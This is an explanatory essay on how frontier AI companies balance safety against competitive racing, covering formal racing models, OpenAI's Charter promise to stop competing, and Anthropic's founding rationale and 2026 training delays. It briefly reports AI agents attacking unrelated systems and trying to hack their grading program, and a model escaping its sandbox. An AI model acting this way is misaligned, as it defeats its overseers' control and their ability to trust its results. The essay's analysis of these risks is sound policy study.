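# Safety and speed in frontier AI: how developers weigh careful building against racing

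## The choice facing a developer that fears its own technology

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies can afford to train such models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, which makes Grok. Executives from all five met President Trump in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They publish many of their models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

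Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Revenue is a rough proxy for what matters in this debate, the capability of a company's models, and a company that stops improving its models can drop off the frontier within months.

Leaders of several of these companies warn that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a company statement that Frazier quotes. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the dangers seriously enough.

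OpenAI's leaders also claim to build AI for the sake of safety, though on somewhat different grounds. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it outstrips people. They count competition as a protection because it helps prevent a concentration of power. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed the plan (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). All of these leaders have a financial stake in the answer. Frazier, who is broadly sympathetic to Amodei, recommends a "healthy degree" of doubt about his policy views for that reason.

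### How developers make a model, and what a lead is worth

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, code and images and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it gets good at predicting what comes next. A frontier run occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months and produces much of the model's raw ability. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program or a person rewards the better attempts. During this later training, the model learns to work as an agent, carrying out long jobs with little supervision, and the developer does much of the work on alignment, which means getting the model to behave as intended. The finished model is a set of weights that a thief could copy.

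Releasing a model takes work beyond building it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), an interface, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal and public-relations work, and extra training in skills that customers want but researchers don't, such as designing slides. The company's own staff can use the model before any of this is done.

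A lead of a few months benefits a developer in several ways. Businesses build their software on the strongest models and plan around release dates. Investors pay for the prospect of further growth. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, though nobody can say how much of that sum such a lead accounts for. Siegler also lists talent among the things the companies race for. Influence is harder to measure, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that a leading company can do more than a follower to improve its rivals' safety practices, an effect he calls the race to the top.

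A lead may also help a company extend it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. The company with the best model therefore also has the best tool for building the next one. This process could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human guidance. Patel thinks the companies expect to earn much more in the long run by being first to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than by selling a little more of what they have today. If he is right, current revenue understates the incentive to be ahead.

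### Racing, and four kinds of danger

Racing here means giving up some safety for speed because a rival might otherwise get ahead. A company can move fast without racing if it skips no safety work. The worry predates the current companies' disputes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed "unsafe development races" among the social conditions that make an AI disaster more likely. They also quote a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny that treats extinction risks as market failures, because whoever invests in reducing them enjoys no perceptible benefit. The same reasoning applies to a developer, which alone loses customers and staff if it delays by a month, while everyone, including its rivals, shares any gain in safety.

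The dangers fall into four groups. One is autonomy risk, or loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and escape human control. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei (2026) cites this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two things that convinced him AI development had to slow.

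Misuse risk comes from people who intend to cause large-scale harm. A typical case is a user who keeps rewording a refused request until the model helps with a biological weapon.

State use covers what governments, including democracies, do with AI in war, surveillance or repression. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's view of AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of nation-states. At home, a security ministry could have AI read every private message in the country, a job that once took thousands of officers, some of whom might have refused.

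Economic disruption means that people lose jobs, income or bargaining power faster than they and their institutions can adapt. Amodei has predicted that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Longport, a news service for investors, reports that he has repeated the prediction. Patel wrote in December 2026 that, as far as the data show, AI had not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, but he expected it to start within a year or two.

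Autonomy risk and misuse risk come from training or guarding a model badly, but state use and economic disruption can cause harm even when a model works as its makers intended. This is one reason developers who rank these dangers differently can end up with different plans.

### The options

A developer that takes these dangers seriously has roughly six courses open to it.

1. It can stay out, or leave. Amodei recalls asking himself early on whether to work in the field at all. His objection to abstaining is that it deprives people of AI's benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers.
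2. It can build behind the frontier, letting others set the pace while it studies and sells models that are nearly as good. This costs revenue and some influence. How much influence is in dispute, and Amodei himself concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.
3. It can build at the frontier with safeguards, which is Anthropic's bet.
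4. It can slow down alone, whatever its rivals do. This is unilateral restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, and both acknowledged that doing so has a competitive cost, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported.
5. It can try to slow down together with others, by agreement or by law. This is coordinated restraint. Among companies, some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. Among states it raises the question of what to do about China, where LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* distinguishes two main proposals: throttling Chinese development, for instance with export controls on chips, and striking a deal.
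6. It can stop. Amodei considers a general stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Pacing, a word that spread through the industry in 2026, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It covers the fourth and fifth options but not the sixth. A developer can also combine options. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic was building at the frontier, holding back some of its own work, and asking for laws that would slow everyone.

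### Slowing training, release or internal use

"Slowing down" can mean three different things, which news reports easily confuse. When Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Eadicicco (2026) led with a pause on releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, while Ortutay led with a delay in training. Both were right, because Anthropic had announced limits of all three kinds. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes them.

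| What the developer delays | What can carry on meanwhile | What Anthropic did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sale and use of existing models; smaller experiments | Moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest |
| Release | Use of the new model by the company's own staff, including for research | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved |
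| Internal use | Testing of the new model | Limited full internal deployment of one frontier model pending more tests; adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capabilities research |

Only a delay in training postpones the creation of the new ability. Even then, the postponement is shorter than the delay, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. The extra time would go unused if the company were not also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects.

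Delaying a model's release keeps it away from customers who would misuse it, but doesn't by itself stop the model from misbehaving inside the company. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

A company can also withhold a model from the public while using it to build its successor. Patel thinks this is backwards, because safeguards too weak for public use are also too weak for the far more dangerous job of building the next model. He expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, since preparing a release takes effort away from research, and since a delay of the same number of months means a larger difference in capability as progress speeds up. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days,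 before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days before that work starts. He doesn't want companies to skip safeguards to meet this requirement, and he would accept public versions that refuse to do advanced AI research.

### The counterfactual question

The merits of each option depend on how much the danger would change if this one developer acted differently, given what the others would then do. Amodei makes the case for founding Anthropic in these terms, arguing that by building carefully and leading its rivals to do the same, the company could leave the world in less danger than if nobody had founded it. The comparison is with a world that has the other developers but not Anthropic. The case would be much harder to make if the comparison were with a world without advanced AI.

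Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race depends on how likely it is to finish first and how it affects its competitors, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that only the first very powerful system matters, and that a careless company with no competitors would build it with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A careful company then enters, whose own system would carry a 5% chance, and the pressure leads the careless one to cut corners, raising its figure to 15%. If each is equally likely to finish first, the total risk is the average of 5% and 15%, or 10%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. If the careful company has a two-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk falls to a little over 8%. If the odds stay even but its example leads the other to take more care, so that the careless figure settles at 11%, the risk is 8%. But if its success also draws in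 a third, equally hasty company, its chance of finishing first drops and the risk rises again. The calculation also leaves out time. With more companies competing, the system probably arrives sooner, and everyone else has fewer years to prepare.

People who disagree about Anthropic mostly disagree about these quantities. Amodei grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but holds that the company's record vindicates the strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race toward both superintelligence and better safety practices. He thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate, so he considers this a poor trade, particularly if a company could set the same example from second place.

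The same test applies to smaller decisions, such as delaying pretraining by six weeks. If rivals carry on, the next jump in capability arrives at about the same time, and the company that waited has better security and a smaller lead. If rivals were hurrying mainly to keep up with that company, they may slow down too, which delays progress across the frontier. Outsiders can sometimes see which of these happened, but they can never see what would have happened if the company did not exist. Companies can easily believe that "someone else would have done it anyway" when the action is profitable, and if every rival believes it, none of them slows down.

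## 2013 to 2020: the first models of racing, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A careful company that joins a race may push its rivals into taking less care. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much care competitors would give up if all of them were rational and none wanted a disaster. They wrote the paper at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, two years before OpenAI was founded, and researchers studying AI racing have often returned to their model since.

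### A race with one finish line

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which covers talent, money and whatever else makes it quick. Each also picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winning team's safety level is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

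A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing to a rival whose AI works safely. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better by overtaking when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, which is s = min(1, Δ/e). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and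 Harack, 2021) gives the same formula, with the payoffs written out more fully than in the original.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but that would be no better for it than losing. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can choose s = 1, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

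With enmity at 0.5, both teams would prefer that both take full precautions. The leader's payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the runner-up's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if only the leader returned to full precautions, the runner-up would overtake it.

The enmity in this derivation is the runner-up's. How careful the leader can be depends on the size of its lead and on how much the runner-up minds losing, and the leader's own goodwill adds no safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, similarly finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

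People can also change enmity. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which companies pledge part of any very large profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. If companies pledge half and value the causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader in the example can raise its safety level to 0.8.

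### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but cutting corners matters more when μ is low.

They then varied what the teams know. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where that team wins, which are 1/n of the total when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win, so cutting its own safety adds less to the overall chance of disaster.

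Their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and when they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk when μ is low but can lower it when μ is high. When μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

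Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because teams that discover they are close cut corners. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the last column. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of states competing over a dangerous military technology, finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Frontier developers publish test scores and sell access to their models, so each knows roughly how capable the others' models are, except for those kept in-house.

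The percentages deserve little weight because every team in the model has the same enmity, knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, and chooses only once. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that underestimates it will cut corners even with no rival close behind. The claim that close, hostile races are more dangerous looks more reliable, and economists were still building on it in their 2026 models, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

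### A race in many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps, in which teams earn money along the way and imitate whatever works for others. At each step a team plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs extra, while playing unsafe adds no cost and moves the team v times as fast. Competing teams split a small benefit at every step, in proportion to their speed, and there is a much larger prize at the end. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and a team that does so half the time runs half that risk. An observer may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing for that step.

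When the prize is large and near, it outweighs everything else, and the outcome of the game depends on two thresholds. Two safe teams split the prize, and each team's share per step is defined as 1 unit. Two unsafe teams finish v times sooner but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)v per step on average. Both teams are better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/v.

They may still choose to be unsafe, because an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2(1 − p)v, and leaves the safe team with almost nothing. Safety spreads by imitation only if safe teams earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of both, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3v).

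If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Teams face a dilemma between these values. At p = 50%, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 0.75 each, but a team that cuts corners alone earns 1.5. All teams therefore end up cutting corners and earn less than if they had all stayed safe.

Han and colleagues want rules that enforce safety in this middle band. Above it, teams already play safe because they fear a setback. Below it, they argue, safety rules would do harm by delaying benefits that are worth the risk. The band widens when more than two teams compete, because a larger field is more likely to contain someone who cuts corners and wins. If the prize is far off, teams depend on what they earn at each step. Safe play then usually prevails, and the chance of getting caught cutting corners matters more than speed. In some of those cases,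 Han and colleagues would have regulators encourage risk-taking.

This advice depends on how harm is defined in the game. In the main version, the team that causes a setback loses its winnings; in a variant, the racers share the loss. Nobody outside the race loses anything in either version. When v is 1.5, a 20% chance of a setback falls in the band where haste is preferable in the game. That conclusion is defensible if a setback only means lost profits, but absurd if it means a catastrophe that kills bystanders. A regulator would also need to know p and v, at least roughly, to tell which band the industry was in.

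A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), simulated populations of 100 or more players. It found less corner-cutting, and less need for regulation, when a few players have many competitors and most have few. It suggests that regulators could steer a whole population through a well-connected minority. It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another. Their situation looks more like the original game and its dilemma.

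### Racing as a problem of cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the economics of product safety to the same dilemma. They note that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early but don't generally race to the bottom on safety, probably because customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a neural network is, and even its makers can't fully judge. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

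Their model has two companies that each either develop responsibly ("cooperate") or don't ("defect"). A company should cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is now the probability that the rival cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. Cooperation becomes more attractive as p, a or b rises, and as c or d falls.

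With the payoffs from the race above (a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = 0.75), this formula implies that a company does better by defecting whatever its rival does, so even complete trust isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. If inspections and liability cut c to 0.9 and d to 0.3, the company does better by cooperating when it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to cooperate. Verification matters so much because good evidence about the rival's conduct can then change the company's decision.

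Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict, doing joint safety research, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards or penalizing low ones. Companies could open up gradually, with each step depending on the last, so that none is badly exposed at any one time. They would still compete in research and products. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats can expect others to retaliate later.

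They also give a reason to doubt that companies can do this alone. The American nuclear industry regulates itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. One explanation is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can impose real penalties.

Askell and colleagues mostly want evidence about conduct, which need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safer when they know less about each other's capabilities. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who checks how a company tests its strongest model will learn how strong it is. Armstrong and colleagues also conceded in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

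Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out partial cooperation, unintentional neglect of safety, and the possibility that companies cannot tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. They also note that the advantage of being first, which creates the problem, may be smaller than people assume. A footnote adds that if progress becomes very fast, the race may resemble a game with only one round, where the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone, and cooperation would become harder as the stakes rose.

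### Why OpenAI's founders joined the race

OpenAI's founders had a simpler argument. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, later a co-founder and early funder, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later, Altman proposed a small lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology.

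Google already owned DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders feared what DeepMind might do if it succeeded. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, wrote that they shared Musk's worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and added that the corporate structure Musk wanted might give him the same power. In the 2013 model, this fear counts as high enmity, the condition under which racers give up the most safety.

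OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI widely. Brockman explained in March 2016 that many agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check. This addresses concentrated power but does little to prevent accidents, which an extra team usually makes more likely in the racing model. Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, it didn't follow that another developer would make it safer.

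OpenAI's arrival had some immediate effects on the competition. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers, and asked to raise salaries. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's pay by $100,000 each. By July 2017, Sutskever was arguing that building safe AGI required having the best AI results every year, and he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk at Tesla, warned that a lab that couldn't afford to compete with Google but still published its research might be "making things worse" by giving Google free advances.

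### The promise to stop competing

That same day, Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on course for certain failure against Google. Brockman replied with a plan for a major expansion. Under the heading "Moral high ground", he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race".

OpenAI turned this into a commitment in the Charter it adopted in April 2018. The company said it feared that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details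 case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

On paper, this is the right kind of promise. The Charter also counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve it, which amounts to declaring an enmity of zero. If the runner-up in a race really felt that way, the leader could take every precaution, however slim its lead. Askell and colleagues cite the promise to stop competing as a step that companies can take to avoid a harmful race.

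It is much harder to see how OpenAI could have applied its promise to stop competing. Nobody can measure whether a project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI in two years, and the best evidence of a rival's progress is often available only inside that rival. The promise also assumes that one project is visibly ahead. In a close race, where the danger is greatest, each company can sincerely believe it will succeed first, and if both had made the same promise, each could wait for the other to stop. If a rival were far ahead, the promise would be easier to apply but would matter less, because the rival would already have time to be careful.

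OpenAI would also have decided whether the rival was value-aligned. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. The Charter also required OpenAI to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating safe policies would not be enough, and a company that does this will rarely be clearly behind.

The clause might have worked with a trigger tied to tests that outsiders could run, an independent judge, and terms agreed beforehand with a particular rival. The Charter included none of them. As written, the clause probably could have applied only to a friendly project that had a clear lead, was willing to show OpenAI its work, and wanted the help.

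When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019, a draft announcement said that investors had signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their returns, and that the company would merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this commitment as a sign that the company's incentives were sound. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise to step aside. The old Charter, including that promise, remained on the company's website.

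## 2021 to 2024: the case for a cautious company at the frontier

OpenAI's founders wanted a careful company to build advanced AI before Google did. Five years later, some of OpenAI's senior staff decided that a different careful company was needed. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

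*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, cites a person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said that Amodei distrusted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei would say only that Anthropic's founders trusted one another and shared the same values. At OpenAI, he had helped discover scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. This also worried him, because it meant a rival needed no rare insight to build a dangerous system. "Anyone can build it if they have enough money," he told Perrigo, and he feared that market incentives would undermine safety.

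The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against investors' returns. They also gave a separate trust, whose members own no shares, the power to elect some of the board and eventually most of it. This makes it easier for the company to give up profit for safety, though Perrigo points out that power still lies with a small, unaccountable group.

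### The founding argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the company's reasoning. Combined with Amodei's later essays, it makes roughly the following argument.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. Researchers need frontier models to learn how to make powerful AI safe.
3. A company at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law.
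4. A careful company at the frontier therefore lowers the total risk.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise: that the research and influence do more good than the extra competitor does harm.

### Was powerful AI coming anyway?

Anthropic based its forecast of AI progress on scaling. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year, and it had room to keep growing because a run still cost far less than a scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope. The company thought these trends supported a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It wrote that it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected.

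By 2021 several rich companies could see the same trends, so at least one would very probably have kept scaling even without Anthropic. It's less clear that scaling would have continued at the same speed. Anthropic's founders had done a great deal to speed up the progress they were predicting, by making the scaling laws precise and leading the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

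Other critics reject the premise. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on a well-known critique of large language models wrote in 2023 that the race was "not a preordained path" but a set of profit-driven decisions, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They are right that people were choosing to race. But a single company has to take its rivals' choices as given unless it can change them, and Anthropic's third premise is that it can. The two premises are consistent only if a company has much more influence over how its rivals build AI than over whether and how fast they do. That may be true, since a rival usually gives up less by adding safeguards than by stopping, but it requires a separate argument.

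### Why study the largest models?

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research at the frontier. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers, might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge a hard question. Researchers also need to know whether methods that work today will still work on larger models. And if large models prove very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it.

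Researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or change its training need the model itself, so buying access to another company's model would not be enough. This is a good argument for having safety researchers inside frontier companies. It is a weaker argument for founding another frontier company, since some of these researchers could have worked at OpenAI or Google if those employers let them do the work and acted on the results. Amodei's group had evidently lost confidence that OpenAI would do so.

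Some useful research also didn't require frontier models. Anthropic's researchers had found a mechanism in small language models that seemed to explain much of how models learn from examples in a prompt. They also planned to train deception into models too small to be dangerous, so they could study it safely. There is a stronger case for using large models to test whether such findings carry over than to make the findings.

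Research access doesn't require selling the model either, but a company may need to sell it to cover the cost of training. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train and that frontier models in 2024 would cost around $1 billion. On that trend, the next generation would cost closer to $10 billion. A company that wants to keep studying the best models has to find such sums repeatedly, most obviously from customers and investors.

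How much the research is worth depends on how hard safety turns out to be. *Core views* describes three possibilities:

| How hard safety is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|
| Existing methods are nearly enough | Speed up beneficial uses and work on misuse and social disruption |
| Catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
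| Nobody can make very advanced AI safe | Gather the evidence and sound the alarm |

Anthropic expected to make the most difference in the middle case. Bringing powerful AI forward would do the most harm in the worst case, and Anthropic warned that this case might look like the best one until very powerful systems already existed. It said it should therefore act as though it might be in the worst case until it had good evidence otherwise, which is demanding for a company that also has to keep up with its competitors.

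### The race to the top

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found *Core views* unpersuasive. In his notes, titled *Anthropic*, he objected that the document did not discuss the incentives that would push the company to accelerate, or why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

Amodei's answer is the race to the top, which he says in his November 2026 essay works in three ways: rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented people and so put pressure on other employers, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He stresses that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

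Amodei's best example comes from recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice (he calls it X). When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the press.

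This supplies the mechanism that Matuschak found missing. It's believable because a frontier company can lose a lot when a few top researchers go elsewhere. But the account is Amodei's own, and he doesn't name the practices or say how much sacrifice they required. Recruitment pressure should work best on practices that candidates can see from outside and rivals can adopt with little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy or funding a research team. It gives a rival much less reason to hold back a finished model for six months, especially if other good candidates want to work wherever the strongest model is.

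By 2024 there was some outward evidence for this case, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies similar to the one Anthropic adopted in 2023. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo that such policies were welcome but "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments now had to build the rules around them. Anthropic also wanted laws. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023 and hoped that voluntary policies would eventually lead to binding ones. Some opponents called this an attempt to write rules that favored large companies, which he denied.

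### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and Amodei decided that summer not to release it. He feared that a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic used the model for safety research instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

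Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given away the lead in consumer AI by making it, NDTV reported. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" in return.

Anthropic waited more than six months to release Claude, but this seems to have delayed the public race by at most roughly the time between when Claude could have been released and when ChatGPT was. Some people in the AI safety community suspect that the delay was even shorter, because word of Claude reached OpenAI and encouraged it to launch its own chatbot. The evidence for this is secondhand, but if it is true, an unreleased model can add to competitive pressure.

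Holding Claude back may also have had a downside. The release of ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and releasing Claude earlier might have alerted them sooner. He told Perrigo he suspected that waiting was right, but "it's not totally clear-cut".

Amodei compares the episode to a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem as in the 2019 racing models. Anthropic had cooperated alone and lost out as a result. The decision is good evidence that its leaders would give up money for safety, at least while the company was small. It also suggests that one company can do little to delay a race when another is a few months behind. Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang" because only a couple of companies could see how powerful the models were. Once the public could see it too, Anthropic had no similar opportunity.

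### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

By July 2023, Anthropic was competing directly with OpenAI. That month, Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, described the nervous mood at the company's headquarters before a new release. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed on June 20, and TIME's *The Leadership Brief* called it the company's "latest broadside" in a race Amodei had feared. By then, Anthropic had grown to about 500 people and raised more than $7 billion.

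Critics say that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and employees the impression that the company would stay slightly behind the frontier, and that these releases broke that understanding. Others who followed the company closely say they had never heard of such a policy before Claude 3 came out. *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind, but it does commit the company to "make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

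Anthropic's defenders can point to the 2022 delay and to the company's general practice of not publishing research that makes models more capable. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Defenders can also argue that OpenAI and Google had more money and would have trained stronger models whatever Anthropic did.

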